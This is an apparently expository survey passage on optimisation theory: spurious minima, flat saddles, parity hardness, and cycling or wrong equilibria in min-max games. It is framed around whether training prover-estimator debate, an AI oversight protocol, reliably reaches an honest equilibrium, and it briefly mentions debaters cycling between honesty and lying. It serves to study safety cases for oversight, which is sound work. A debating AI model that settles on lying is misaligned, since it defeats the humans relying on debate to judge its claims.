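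Adding neurons can open an exit, and Ding, Li and Sun (2026), in *A Geometric Characterization of the Stationary Plateau for Two-Layer Neural Networks*, work out when it does. They start from a bad minimum of a small network and split one neuron into copies. The copies have the same incoming weights and divide the outgoing weight between them, so the larger network computes the same function as before and is still at a critical point. What happens next depends on how the loss curves when the copies move apart:

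- If it curves up in some directions and down in others, every way of dividing the weight gives a saddle, and training can get out.
- If it curves up in all directions, the point remains a local minimum as long as every copy has a positive share.
- If the original neuron was dead, in the sense that small changes to its weights had no effect on its output, every way of dividing the weight gives another local minimum.

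### How often random starts end in a trap

Safran and Shamir (2017), in *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, proved that bad local minima exist and counted how many training runs ended in them. A fixed "teacher" network of ReLU neurons produces the targets, and a "student" network of the same kind learns to match them. The inputs are drawn from a Gaussian distribution, and the loss is averaged over the whole distribution, so the bad minima can't be caused by a shortage of data. The teacher's weight vectors are orthogonal. A student with as many neurons as the teacher can match it perfectly.

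Safran and Shamir ran gradient descent from 1,000 random starts for each combination of sizes. These are the shares of runs that they verified as ending at a bad local minimum:

| Teacher neurons | Student of equal size | One extra neuron | Two extra neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.3% | 0% | 0% |
| 10 | 34.6% | 0.1% | 0% |
| 14 | 73.6% | 5.5% | 0% |
| 18 | 90% | 36.9% | 0% |

Increasing network size alone made the problem of bad minima worse, but giving the student spare neurons, beyond the number in the teacher, greatly reduced it. Safran and Shamir found no bad minima with two or more spare neurons, though they tested students of at most 20 neurons.

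A training run stops only close to a critical point, so they also had to prove that a true minimum was nearby. They used exact computer arithmetic to bound the gradient, the curvature and the rate at which the curvature changes. If the gradient is tiny and the loss clearly curves upward in every direction, there is a local minimum close by, in their cases within two millionths of the stopping point. This proves that bad minima exist when the student and teacher networks are the same size, for sizes from 6 to 20 neurons. The result also holds for nearly all randomly chosen teachers of those sizes when the inputs have many dimensions.

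These minima were not very bad, however. With 20 neurons, the student's mean squared error at a bad minimum averaged about 0.066, which is about 1% of the variance of the teacher's output (about 6.8). An approximate equilibrium might allow a gap of that size, but nobody knows how large the corresponding gap would be in a debate.

Huang and colleagues explain that in the trapped networks, some of the student's neurons point away from the teacher neurons they should match, and the others tilt slightly to make up for the error. In Safran and Shamir's six-neuron case, five student neurons nearly match their counterparts and lean a little towards the sixth teacher neuron, while the remaining student neuron points away from it. Turning that last neuron slightly would upset this balance and increase the loss. Huang and colleagues sort the minima into families by how many student neurons point away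 from their counterparts. Each family has its own loss, so training runs end at a few separate loss levels.

They then tracked 10,000 random starts with a teacher of 17 neurons. A student of 17 neurons reached the global minimum in 13% of runs, which is consistent with Safran and Shamir's finding that about 90% of such runs got stuck. The share rose to 59% with 18 neurons and 99.6% with 19. In the same paper's comparison of training methods, however, plain gradient descent with 19 neurons succeeded in 77.5% of runs, so the benefit of the second extra neuron is less certain than that of the first.

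Adding one spare neuron eliminated the family of minima with one stray neuron, which had accounted for 28% of runs. Arjevani and Field had already proved in *Annihilation of Spurious Minima in Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (2022) that one or two extra neurons turn several infinite families of symmetric minima into saddles. But Huang and colleagues found that minima with two or more stray neurons survived. Some of these are new arrangements that could not be produced by adding an idle neuron to a trapped smaller network. The results also apply to SGD that uses fresh data at each step, because in high dimensions and with small enough steps it follows the same path as exact gradient descent.

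This is the most direct evidence that training does end in bad minima, but it comes from very small networks. Which neurons count as spare also depends on the size of the teacher network, and real tasks have no teacher network. Nobody knows how many neurons a skilled and honest debating policy needs, so we can't tell whether a given model has any to spare.

### Slopes that look like minima

Some apparent minima are really slopes too gentle to notice. Martinelli, van Meegen and colleagues (2025), in *Flat Channels to Infinity in Neural Loss Landscapes*, trained small fully connected networks on regression tasks, in which the network learns to predict a number. Many runs entered what they call a channel to infinity. In a channel, the incoming weights of two neurons become more and more alike, while their outgoing weights grow without limit, one positive and the other negative. The two outputs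 almost cancel. What remains approximates the derivative of the activation function σ:

[σ(z + ε) − σ(z − ε)] / 2ε ≈ σ′(z)

Here z is the neurons' shared total and ε measures the difference between them. As ε shrinks, the approximation improves and the loss falls slightly, but the outgoing weights must grow in proportion to 1/ε. The slope along the channel shrinks with the cube of ε, so bringing the neurons ten times closer together makes it a thousand times gentler.

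In a test network with only four weights, SGD and its popular variant Adam easily reached the entrance to the channels but stalled soon afterwards. A channel's sides get steeper as it flattens along its length, until steps of a fixed size can no longer follow it. The run then appears to have reached a flat local minimum.

In experiments by Martinelli and colleagues, a substantial share of training runs from standard random starts ended in channels on every dataset they tried, and the share was higher when the target function was rougher. Ending in a channel is not necessarily a failure, because the losses there were similar to those at ordinary minima, and in the four-weight network the end of one channel was the best solution. As in the experiment by Choromanska and colleagues, though, every run may have missed a much better solution. Martinelli and colleagues expect channels in large models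 too, but have not yet measured how common they are.

In the same experiments, 10% to 30% of runs with networks that had no biases ended on flat stretches of true local minima, where two neurons had become exact duplicates, as in the splitting described by Ding and colleagues. Adding biases removed almost all of these stretches.

### Removing a trap with a skip connection

Zimmermann, Grillo and colleagues (2026) prove in *Removing Spurious Minima for Planar Features by Skip Connections* that a student network learning from a particular small teacher has a bad local minimum at every width from three neurons upwards. The teacher has two inputs and three ReLU neurons, whose weight vectors point at angles of 0, 150 and 240 degrees. In the wider students, the extra neurons are duplicates of one neuron in the three-neuron minimum, and the loss curves so that splitting this neuron creates no path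 of decreasing loss out of the minimum.

They also prove that adding a skip connection, which adds a learned linear function of the input directly to the output, can remove bad local minima. Suppose both networks have a skip connection, the teacher's output weights are positive, and its weight vectors lie in a single plane. If the student is at least as wide as the teacher, then every local minimum at which the student has no negative output weights is a perfect fit.

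The explanation uses the identity ReLU(z) = |z|/2 + z/2, which splits the teacher into an absolute-value half and a linear half. Without a skip connection, the student's neurons must match both halves with the same weights, and a change that improves the fit to one can worsen the fit to the other. The skip connection fits the linear half, so the neurons only have to fit the absolute-value half. Zimmermann and colleagues found the proofs with substantial help from AI and checked them in Lean, a proof-checking program.

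They did not measure how often training falls into the three-neuron trap, and they note that their theorems do not imply that any particular training method converges. The theorem also leaves open whether bad minima remain where the student has negative output weights. The result might also apply to transformers, which have skip connections around their layers, but the proof depends on a formula for one hidden layer that has no counterpart in deeper networks.

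## The view that hard problems and flat regions are the real obstacle

Training can fail even when the loss has no bad local minima. Some tasks give gradient descent almost no information about which way to move, and some regions of the loss are so flat that training would take an impractical number of steps.

### A task with almost no gradient

The standard example of such a task is parity. The input is a string of n random bits, and the answer is 1 if the bits in some hidden subset have an odd sum and 0 otherwise. If the subset consists of the first, third and fourth bits, the answer for 10110 is 1, because they add up to 3. The learner sees many strings with their answers and must work out the answers for new strings.

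Shoshani and Shamir (2025) note in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* that a network with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons can represent parity using one more neuron than there are bits in the subset. The examples also contain enough information to identify the subset. Each one is a linear equation in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0, so Gaussian elimination, the textbook method for simultaneous equations, finds the subset from a number of examples roughly proportional to n.

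Gradient descent uses the examples differently, because it averages over them. To see what gets lost, write the bits as +1 and −1, so that the parity of a subset S is a product of bits, p_S. If f is the network's output and the loss is half the mean squared error, the gradient for one weight w is

average of (f × ∂f/∂w) − average of (p_S × ∂f/∂w)

Only the second average depends on the hidden subset. It measures how strongly the parity correlates with g = ∂f/∂w. Any two different parities agree on exactly half of all strings, so they are uncorrelated. The squared correlations of g with all 2ⁿ parities therefore add up to the average of g². If |g| never exceeds 1, the typical correlation is at most about 2^(−n/2).

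With 30 bits, the correlation is about 1 in 33,000. Detecting such a weak signal through sampling noise takes about a billion examples, roughly the number of possible 30-bit strings. With 100 bits, the correlation is about 10⁻¹⁵. *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* (2017) uses this kind of calculation to show that the gradient barely varies with the hidden subset, no matter how complex the network is.

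*Exploring Parity Challenges in Reinforcement Learning through Curriculum Learning with Noisy Labels* (2023) describes an experiment in which a small network did no better than chance at 30 bits, and attributes such failures to training getting trapped in local optima. But the calculation doesn't show that, because a gradient that is almost the same for every target is little evidence of whether there is a minimum nearby.

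### When the hardness theorem covers SGD

In 1998 Kearns proved that no statistical-query learner can learn every parity unless it makes exponentially many queries or gets exponentially precise answers. Such a learner receives only averages of functions it chooses, taken over all the examples and accurate to within a tolerance τ, and never sees individual examples. As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains, one query can effectively test only about 1/τ² parities out of the 2ⁿ possible on n bits. With a tolerance of 0.001, that is about a million per query. There are about 10³⁰ parities of 100 bits, so the search would take about 10²⁴ queries.

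Gradient descent on the average loss is a statistical-query learner, since every component of the gradient is an average. SGD might not be, because a small batch reveals something about individual examples. *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning* (Abbe, Kamath and colleagues, 2021) shows that the answer depends on batch size and gradient precision. Suppose each batch has b examples and the computer rounds gradients to multiples of ρ. If b is much larger than log(n)/ρ², SGD is no more powerful than a statistical-query learner, and Kearns's bound applies. If b is below 1/(8ρ), SGD can imitate any algorithm that learns from examples, including Gaussian elimination. With ρ = 0.001, the bound applies to batches of many millions but not to batches smaller than 125. Imitating another algorithm this way has little practical value, because it needs a network designed to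 carry out that algorithm.

The bound also shows only that every learner fails on some parity, not which one, so it can't explain why ordinary networks struggle with the parity of all the bits, which is a single fixed function. Shoshani and Shamir proved that networks with one hidden layer fail to learn any fixed parity of sufficient size when training adds random noise, as large as the starting weights, at every step. For example, with 2,000 bits, 2,001 neurons, starting weights with a variance of 1 and 1,000 training steps, the final score is almost certainly below 10⁻⁴⁸ on a scale from 0 (useless) to 1 (perfect). Because the proof relies on the noise, it doesn't cover plain gradient descent.

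Parities of a few bits are much easier to learn than parities of many, because the learner has fewer bits to get right at once. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022) notes that a statistical-query learner can do little better than trying every subset of the right size. Among 100 bits, there are 161,700 subsets of three bits but about 17 trillion subsets of ten.

### A family of networks with hard tasks and benign minima

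Kearns's bound implies that gradient descent fails on some targets, but doesn't show how. Furman and colleagues looked for a model that contains such targets and is still simple enough to analyse. Linear networks are unsuitable because they can't compute parity.

A tree tensor network replaces a linear network's chain of matrices with a tree. Each node takes several vectors and returns one. Its output is linear in each input vector when the others stay fixed, just as the product xy is linear in x and in y separately but not in both together. The trainable weights are the tensors, or arrays of numbers, that define the nodes.

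These networks can compute logical functions. If the vector (1, 0) represents 0 and (0, 1) represents 1, a node with the right tensor computes XOR, which takes two bits and returns 1 if exactly one of them is 1. A tree of n − 1 XOR nodes computes the parity of n bits, and similar trees compute any logical formula that uses each input only once. The family therefore contains every parity function, so Kearns's bound applies to it as it does to ordinary networks.

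Furman and colleagues prove that if the network can represent the target exactly, every local minimum in this family that is also a minimum-norm point is global, with zero loss. At a minimum-norm point, no other weights that compute the same function have a smaller sum of squares. The loss is the squared error averaged over all inputs. Since the theorem also holds for the hard targets, something other than bad minima must explain why training fails on them, at least in runs that stay at minimum-norm points.

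A second theorem shows that at any critical point that isn't a global minimum, some connection in the tree carries fewer dimensions of information than it could, so the network behaves like a smaller one. The proof that minimum-norm points of this kind are saddles also shows why they can be so flat. Suppose the unused capacity spans a connected region of N nodes. Changing only some of these nodes along their unused directions has no effect, because an unchanged neighbour multiplies the change by zero. Changing all N by a small amount t shifts the output by an amount proportional to tᴺ, and some choice of directions makes the loss fall. Because t is small, the loss falls more slowly when N is larger.

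For parity, Furman and colleagues examine the point where every tensor entry is ½, so that the network gives equal weight to both answers on every n-bit string. Within a small distance r of this point, the loss can fall by at most a constant times r^(n/2+1). The exponent is so high because the n/2 nodes that read the input and the one that gives the answer must all change before the output correlates with parity. With 64 bits, the exponent is 33, so halving r divides the bound by more than eight billion. Numerical checks with 4 and 8 bits suggest that the saddle is even flatter than the bound implies.

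This makes flat saddles a good candidate for the mechanism behind the hardness, but no one has shown that training runs pass close to this saddle. The saddle also arises in learning the parity of all the bits, whereas Kearns's bound applies to learning the parity of an unknown subset.

### What the conditions leave out

The minimum-norm condition is less restrictive than it sounds. With very small steps, a training run that starts at a minimum-norm point stays at such points, and weight decay pulls other runs towards them exponentially fast. But weight decay also changes the loss, and the theorem applies to the loss without it. In the earlier example of three multiplied weights, which is a tiny tree tensor network, weight decay turned the saddle at the origin into a bad local minimum.

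Without the condition, bad minima exist. Furman and colleagues construct one in which the network has learned two of the three parts of its target. To learn the third part, three vectors must grow from zero. If each has size s, learning this part lowers the loss by an amount proportional to s³. However, leftover entries in the central tensor cause the same vectors to produce errors that raise the loss by an amount proportional to s², which is larger when s is small. Such a minimum can still be escaped, like those in the wide networks of Petzka and Sminchisescu, because from every non-optimal point some path leads to a lower loss without ever going up.

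The restriction to representable targets matters more in practice. If the network can't match the target exactly, bad minima appear even in very simple trees where each connection carries a single number. There is seldom a guarantee that a model can represent a real task perfectly, and nobody has one for honest debating. Networks with loops can have bad minima too. Ordinary networks also use every input many times, rather than once as a tree does. The theorem shows that a task can be hard without bad minima. Because of these restrictions, it doesn't rule them out in transformers, and it is compatible with the bad minima that other theorists have found in ReLU networks.

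Furman and colleagues checked their two main theorems in Lean. AI models wrote the formal proofs, and the researchers confirmed that the formal statements matched those in the paper. This process exposed a gap in the written argument for a target of all zeros, which they then filled. They did not formalise the results about paths or the parity saddle.

### How long it takes to leave a flat saddle

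A simple example shows how strongly the delay depends on flatness. Suppose k weights, all equal to w, are multiplied together, and the loss is (wᵏ − 1)²/2. Under gradient descent with small steps, each weight grows at a rate of (1 − wᵏ)wᵏ⁻¹, or about wᵏ⁻¹ while w is small. These are the approximate times for w to grow to about 1:

| Number of weights (k) | Starting from 0.1 | Starting from 0.01 |
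|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 5 |
| 3 | 9 | 100 |
| 6 | 2,500 | 25 million |

With a step size of 0.1, one unit of time is ten steps. Starting from 0.01, two weights need about 50 steps and six weights need about 250 million. Making the starting value ten times smaller adds few steps with two weights but makes the wait ten thousand times longer with six.

Rawal and DeWeese (2026), in *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks*, prove the same pattern for nonlinear networks with smooth activation functions. If r layers start at a small scale ε and the others at normal scale, the time to escape the saddle grows with log(1/ε) when r is 2 and with 1/ε^(r−2) when r is 3 or more. The exponent depends on how many layers start small, not on the total depth, so a deep network with normal starting weights need not have this delay. The theory requires the target to have some linear correlation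 with the input, which a parity of two or more bits lacks, and the delay grows as that correlation shrinks.

Some saddles are easy to leave. *Gradient Descent on Two ReLU Neurons* (2026) studies a saddle where two neurons point in the same direction and have to separate. In its experiments, the time to separate grew only with the logarithm of the input dimension, and the rest of the descent took about the same time regardless of the input dimension.

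Escape time also depends on the optimiser. Adam divides each step by the recent size of the gradient, so a small but consistent gradient still produces sizeable steps. With a step size of 0.001 and its usual settings, Adam would finish the six-weight example from 0.01 in fewer than 2,000 steps. Escape times for plain gradient descent are therefore a poor guide to how long a large model would take. Adam's advantage largely disappears when sampling noise is much larger than the gradient, as it is with parity, so the parity calculation still applies.

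### Tasks that can be learned in stages

Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, propose a measure of how much a network must learn at once. Consider two targets that depend on four hidden bits out of d, each written as +1 or −1:

z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃ + z₁z₂z₃z₄

z₁z₂z₃z₄

In the sum, a network can learn z₁ first. It then needs only one new bit to learn z₁z₂, and one more for each later term. With the single product, the network's error does not fall until it responds to all four bits together. The leap complexity of a target is the largest number of new bits that any term adds when the terms are learned in the most favourable order. It is 1 for the sum and 4 for the product.

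Abbe and colleagues conjecture that SGD needs about d^(leap − 1) steps, and never fewer than about d. For 100 bits, ignoring constants, that is about a hundred steps for the sum and a million for the product. They proved a version of this for certain targets with Gaussian inputs, using two-layer networks and a modified form of SGD. *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025) still describes the step count for parities as a conjecture for ordinary networks, with proofs under special assumptions such as added noise.

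Abbe and colleagues trained a network on 100-bit inputs to learn a sum of four products, which introduced 1, 4, 4 and 5 new bits in turn. The loss fell in stages, with a plateau before each new product. By their conjecture, learning a product of six bits would take about 10¹⁰ steps, but adding a product of three of those bits to the target would reduce this to about 10⁴.

No one has measured leap complexity in debate, but the concept raises the question of whether a prover is rewarded for partial progress. If each improvement in an honest argument earned the prover a little more reward, training could proceed in stages. If an honest argument won only once every step was sound and well defended, the reward would be more like the single product.

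### Plateaus that end suddenly

Long plateaus also occur in transformers. Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, trained a one-layer transformer to add neighbouring numbers in a list of 16, keeping only the remainder after division by 17. The loss stayed nearly level for a while and then dropped sharply. During the plateau, the model had learned only the easy part, copying the first number, and filled most of the remaining positions with repeated numbers.

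However, the share of the model's attention on the correct positions rose well before the loss fell. Attention is how a transformer combines information from different positions. Gopalani and Hu shortened the plateau by multiplying the attention at the correct positions by ten, and made it much longer by reducing that attention to a fifth or a half. Starting a new run with the attention weights from a trained model removed the plateau, but starting with the trained weights of the later layers did not.

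This is good evidence that a model can make progress while its loss curve is flat. But Gopalani and Hu could measure that progress only because they knew which positions the model should attend to. They also found the repetition and similar internal changes early in the training of the language models Pythia and OLMo. That links the small experiment to larger models, but it doesn't show that large models have long plateaus on hard skills late in training.

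### Supplying the missing steps

If a task is hard because a model must get many parts right at once, teaching the parts separately should help. For parity, a model can keep a running result and update it one bit at a time. In *Ceiling of a Task* (2026), small transformers trained only on the final answer were 66% accurate on 8 bits and no better than chance (50%) on longer inputs. When the training data included a running result at every position, models that answered without writing out steps solved parity in 15 of 18 runs. Models that wrote out their steps were perfect at every length from 8 to 256 bits, but fell to chance when the researchers erased the steps.

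*Learning through Internalization* (Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) proves that a simplified one-layer transformer can learn parity from written intermediate steps and then, as the training data drops these steps one by one, learn to compute the answer directly. Learning parity from the answers alone is computationally hard. Weights that compute parity directly therefore existed all along, and the curriculum made them reachable. Earlier researchers used a similar curriculum to teach transformers multiplication, which the models had failed to learn directly.

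*Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (2026) proves a related result for deeper transformers and parities of k bits, where k is a fixed share of the n input bits. Its curriculum has log₂ k stages and needs batches of slightly more than n² examples. Without supervision of the intermediate steps, no iterative method with polynomially many samples and queries does better than chance.

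Written steps can help a model learn even when their order is inconsistent. In *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* (2026), transformers learned from written steps to compute the parity of a subset of 50 to 90 bits out of 100. When every example took the bits in the same order, the number of examples needed hardly depended on the subset's size. When the order varied between examples, the number grew roughly in proportion to that size, but this was still far better than training without steps.

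In related experiments by Tsilivis and colleagues, however, models that had absorbed their steps often did worse on unfamiliar kinds of input, apparently because they had learned shortcuts. It's also unclear how far the remedy extends to debate. In all these studies, the researchers knew the correct intermediate results and could put them in the training data. Prover-estimator debate also breaks a claim into subclaims, but the reward comes from the game, and for a question beyond human ability, nobody knows which subclaims are true.

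### Slow runs and stuck runs

It is hard to tell a plateau from a minimum by watching the loss. In the six-weight example, with a starting weight of 0.01 and a step size of 0.1, the loss falls from 0.5 by about 6 × 10⁻¹⁵ over a million steps. On a graph, this run looks exactly like one at a local minimum, and it would pass Buhl and colleagues' test of diminishing returns.

It may also be impossible to tell from a model's outputs whether a run has reached a local minimum or a saddle, because the local minima and saddles that Ding and colleagues obtain by splitting one neuron can all compute the same function.

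More computing can eventually get a run off a plateau, and an easier curriculum can give it a slope to follow. Neither removes the barrier around a true local minimum, although a change of task might happen to carry the weights across it. The noise in SGD can also push a run over a barrier, but Furman and colleagues point out that the expected wait grows exponentially with the height of the barrier relative to the noise. A barrier ten times the noise level lengthens the wait by a factor of about 22,000, and one twenty times the noise level lengthens it by a factor of about 485 million.

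Extra computing isn't always enough, even on a plateau. In the six-weight example, each step should change a weight of 0.01 by about 10⁻¹¹, which is too small to register in the common 32-bit format. Rounding would stop the run permanently, even though the loss has no minimum there. For a parity of 50 unknown bits out of 100, no realistic amount of computing would be enough without a curriculum.

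A company whose debaters have stopped improving therefore can't tell from the reward curve whether to train longer, change the curriculum or start again from different weights. If longer training brings a large improvement, the run was probably on a plateau. If it brings none, the run could still be on a plateau that lasts longer than the company has trained.

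## The view that games add wrong equilibria and endless cycling

Gradient descent on a single loss cannot cycle, because each small enough step lowers the loss and the run therefore never returns to earlier parameters. In a game, an update to the prover lowers the prover's loss, but the estimator's next update may raise it by more, and there may be no single quantity that both updates lower. Training may then never settle, or may settle at an unintended equilibrium.

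### Cycling when neither player has a hard problem

In the simplest example, one player chooses a number x to minimize the product xy, while the other chooses y to maximize it. The only equilibrium is x = y = 0, where neither player can gain by moving alone because the product stays zero. Each player's payoff is linear in the number it chooses, so neither ever faces a bad local minimum.

Under gradient training with step size η, both players move at once:

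new x = x − ηy, new y = y + ηx

Each step multiplies the squared distance from the equilibrium, x² + y², by 1 + η². If the steps are very small, the players circle the equilibrium at a nearly constant distance. With a step size of 0.1, a lap takes about 63 steps and ends 37% further out than it began. The cycle of honesty and lying that Irving and colleagues feared in debate works in much the same way, because each agent adapts to the other's current behaviour, which soon changes.

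There are cures for this particular game. In the extra-gradient method, the players take a trial step, measure the gradients there, and use those gradients to move from where they started. The squared distance then shrinks by about 1% per step and the players spiral inwards. But Hsieh, Mertikopoulos and Cevher (2020), in *The limits of min-max optimization algorithms*, show how fragile the cure is. They add a small term to the payoff, with c a small positive number:

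xy + c(y²/2 − y⁴/4)

This game has a nearly circular loop, of radius about 1.15, that attracts nearby runs even though it contains no critical point. Extra-gradient and several other methods designed to stop cycling end up on the loop with probability close to one if they start near it and take small steps. Adam also failed on this game in the same paper's tests.

Speeding up the y player doesn't help either. With very small steps and any fixed ratio of speeds, this game follows the equations of the van der Pol oscillator, a textbook model of an electrical circuit that always ends in a repeating cycle. In another example by Hsieh and colleagues, a good solution lies inside a loop that repels training runs, so training is very unlikely to find it. They leave open whether such loops occur when training large networks.

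Even if large networks have benign losses, so that neither debater ever faces a bad local minimum, training may not reach equilibrium. Wang's convergence proof for transformers used an inequality by which a small gradient implies a small loss. For a single loss, a uniform inequality of this kind guarantees that gradient descent reaches a global minimum. Mourrat (2026), in *PL conditions do not guarantee convergence of gradient descent-ascent dynamics*, constructs a smooth game with one equilibrium in which both players' losses satisfy such an inequality whatever the opponent does. The players still circle forever from a whole region of starting points. The proof covers infinitely small steps, though Mourrat expects the same result with ordinary ones. Runs that start close enough to the equilibrium do converge, and earlier theorems guarantee convergence from any starting point if one player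 moves much faster than the other.

### A game with a wrong equilibrium

A faster player can cure cycling and still leave training in the wrong place. Suppose player A chooses a number a to maximise the following payoff, and player B chooses b to minimise it:

h(a) + (a − b)², where h(a) = −(a² − 1)² − 0.3a

The function h is the negative of the tilted two-valley loss from the single-weight example, so it has a lower peak near 0.96 and a higher one near −1.04. B's best response is always to copy A, which makes the squared term zero and leaves A with h(a).

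Let A start at 0.5 and take slow steps, while B updates so fast that b always equals a. The gradient of A's payoff is h′(a) + 2(a − b). The second term is zero, so A follows the same path as the single weight and settles near 0.96 with a payoff of −0.29. This is a local equilibrium, since any small move by A lowers its payoff and B is already playing its best response. If A had committed to −1.04, B would have matched it and A's payoff would have been 0.31.

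The better point is a Stackelberg equilibrium with A as the leader, but it is not a Nash equilibrium, which is a pair of policies that are best responses to each other. If B stayed at −1.04, A could jump to 1.35 and score 4.61, mostly for being far from B. As leader, A gains nothing from that jump, because B would follow and leave A with about −1.1. At the worse point, 0.96, A could similarly get 5.07 by jumping to −1.38 if B stayed still. The game has no Nash equilibrium in which each player settles on one number. Testing whether A could do better against a fixed B would therefore show a large gain at both the good point and the bad one.

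If B is slow, the result also depends on where B starts. For example, if both players use a step size of 0.1, with A starting at 0.5 and B at 2, A gains by moving away from B, crosses the hump and ends near −1.04. A crosses only because B's starting point was lucky, and a fast follower would remove that luck. When the follower always plays a best response, the leader faces an ordinary single-loss problem, with whatever bad local minima that loss has.

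### Local solutions for a leader and a follower

Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan (2019), in *What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?*, worked out that a slow leader and a fast follower can be expected to reach what they call a local minimax point. At such a point, the follower cannot gain by a small change, and neither can the leader once the follower replies with its best small adjustment.

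In a game with payoff −x² + 5xy − y², the leader chooses x to minimise the payoff and the follower chooses y to maximise it. If y stayed at 0, the leader would gain by moving away from x = 0, so the origin is not a local equilibrium. But the follower would reply with y = 2.5x, which would raise the payoff to 5.25x². That is worse for the leader than the payoff of 0 at the origin, so the origin is a local minimax point. With very small steps, the players circle the origin if they are equally fast and spiral into it if the follower is any faster.

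Jin and colleagues prove a general version of this. As the ratio of the follower's speed to the leader's grows without limit, the points where gradient training can stably settle become exactly the local minimax points, except in degenerate cases where the follower's payoff is flat in some direction. They also prove that if the follower always responds almost perfectly, the leader gets close to a critical point of its true loss, which is its loss after the follower replies.

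These theorems are good reasons to update the follower faster, but they cover only local solutions. In the game between A and B, the pairs at 0.96 and −1.04 are both local minimax points. Finding the best local minimax point, or the global one, is NP-hard in general.

Sometimes training would move away from the intended equilibrium even if it started there. In the altered xy game of Hsieh and colleagues, the x player's best commitment is x = 0, and y = 1 and y = −1 are equally good replies to it. With either reply, the x player's gradient is not zero, so the next update moves x away from 0. Jin and colleagues prove more generally that a Stackelberg equilibrium need not be a critical point. The theorems about prover-estimator debate do not rule this out.

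### How hard a local equilibrium is to find

Buhl and colleagues' safety case requires only light evidence that training has reached a local equilibrium. This is reasonable when training minimizes a single loss, because gradient descent finds an approximate local minimum of any smooth loss in a number of steps that grows only in proportion to the precision required.

Games are harder in the worst case. *The Complexity of Constrained Min-Max Optimization* (Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis, 2020) studies points where neither player can gain more than a small amount by moving a short distance. If the distance is short enough, such points always exist, but finding one is PPAD-complete. Problems in PPAD always have a solution, but the general method for finding one follows a path that may be exponentially long. The paper also proves, without any unproved assumption, that a method that can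 only look up payoffs and gradients sometimes needs a number of look-ups exponential in the number of weights.

Their proof needed constraints under which the values open to one player depend on what the other has chosen, whereas two networks in training can change their weights independently. *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* (Bernasconi and Castiglioni, 2026) closed this gap by proving that the problem stays PPAD-hard when every weight has its own fixed range. This was difficult because earlier hardness proofs for games made one player imitate the other, and in a zero-sum game the imitated player then has an incentive to escape. The paper also attributes the contrast with single-loss training to the fact that min-max problems lack a quantity that always improves.

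*Homological Barriers to Stable Learning of First-Order Nash Equilibria* (Soleymani, Farina and colleagues, 2026) describes an obstacle that unlimited computing power would not remove. In its example, each player controls three numbers between 0 and 1, and the payoff is only quadratic. The local equilibria, which are the points where neither player's gradient offers an improvement, form a closed loop of six straight edges plus one isolated point. No continuous, deterministic learning rule can both stay put at every local equilibrium and converge stably to the set of them from every starting point. Such a rule would have to shrink a solid block onto a loop without tearing it, which is as impossible as pulling a drumskin onto its rim while the rim stays still.

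The obstacle persists under small changes to the payoff, so it isn't confined to isolated examples. But Soleymani and colleagues' result doesn't cover random methods, discontinuous methods, or methods that aim for one particular equilibrium, and SGD is random. The hardness theorems also concern worst cases. Training a very small network is NP-hard in the worst case too, yet people routinely train networks. Unless every problem in PPAD can be solved efficiently, these results do rule out a general theorem that training always reaches a local equilibrium efficiently. A proof for debate would therefore have to use properties specific to debate.

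### Games in which training provably arrives

Suitable gradient methods find an equilibrium efficiently when the payoff is convex in the minimising player's weights and concave in the maximising player's. The game with payoff xy meets this condition, which is why extra-gradient solves it.

Two-player zero-sum Markov games, in which players choose actions as they move through a series of states, are also tractable when a policy is a table with a probability for each action in each state. Ma (2026), in *Last-Iterate Convergence of Policy Dynamics in Zero-Sum Networked Separable Markov Games*, notes that fast methods exist for bringing the final policy in these games close to equilibrium, not just the average over training. Ma extends this result to some networks of many players who compete in pairs, where reaching an error of ε takes a number of updates proportional to 1/ε. Kalogiannis, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis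 and colleagues (2025), in *Solving Zero-Sum Convex Markov Games*, prove global convergence for a broader family of two-player games, in which each player's preferences may depend on how often it visits each state. In their methods, either the players take turns updating or one player completes an inner round of updates between the other's steps.

Debate is also a zero-sum game with states, but it has far too many states to list in a table. In practice, debaters have to be neural networks, which bring back the non-convexity that the table avoided.

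Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2025), in *Solving Neural Min-Max Games*, come closest to bridging the two cases, and name AI safety debates among the games that motivate them. They assume that the payoff is convex in one network's outputs and concave in the other's, though not in the weights. Under further conditions, two networks that each have one wide hidden layer and update in turn converge to a Nash equilibrium with high probability. The required width grows with n³/d, where n is the number of training examples and d is the number of inputs. For a thousand examples with a hundred inputs each, that is ten million neurons, ignoring other factors.

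The proof also requires one player's step size to be at least 18 times smaller than the other's, and usually far smaller. This is consistent with Mourrat's finding that similar conditions are not enough when both players learn at the same speed. As in the earlier proofs for wide networks, the weights must stay near their random starting values. Each player's output must also enter the payoff in a fixed, simple way, whereas in prover-estimator debate the prover sees the estimator's probabilities and chooses its moves in response.

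### The rules of prover-estimator debate

The guarantee for debate comes from a different kind of argument, which concerns the equilibria of the game and not the path of training. The July 2026 version of the paper by Brown-Cohen and colleagues corrects an error in the main theorem of an earlier version and changes some of the rules. A debate has a depth d, the number of times the players break a claim down, and a stability parameter ρ. It runs as follows:

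1. The prover answers a yes-or-no question, and the estimator gives a probability that the true answer is yes. A random draw with that probability produces a yes or a no. The prover earns 1/ρ^(d+1) if the draw matches its answer.
2. The prover declares the estimator's probability for the current claim too high, too low or about right. It then breaks the claim into q subclaims.
3. The estimator assigns a probability to every combination of true and false subclaims.
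4. A random draw from those probabilities picks one combination, and a fixed procedure works out whether it would make the current claim true. If the prover said "too low", it earns the result (1 for true, 0 for false) minus the estimator's earlier probability. If it said "too high", it earns the opposite amount. These rewards are small in early rounds and grow by a factor of ρ each round.
5. The prover picks one subclaim, and the players repeat steps 2 to 4 with it. After d rounds a human judges the last claim directly, and that verdict replaces the random draw.

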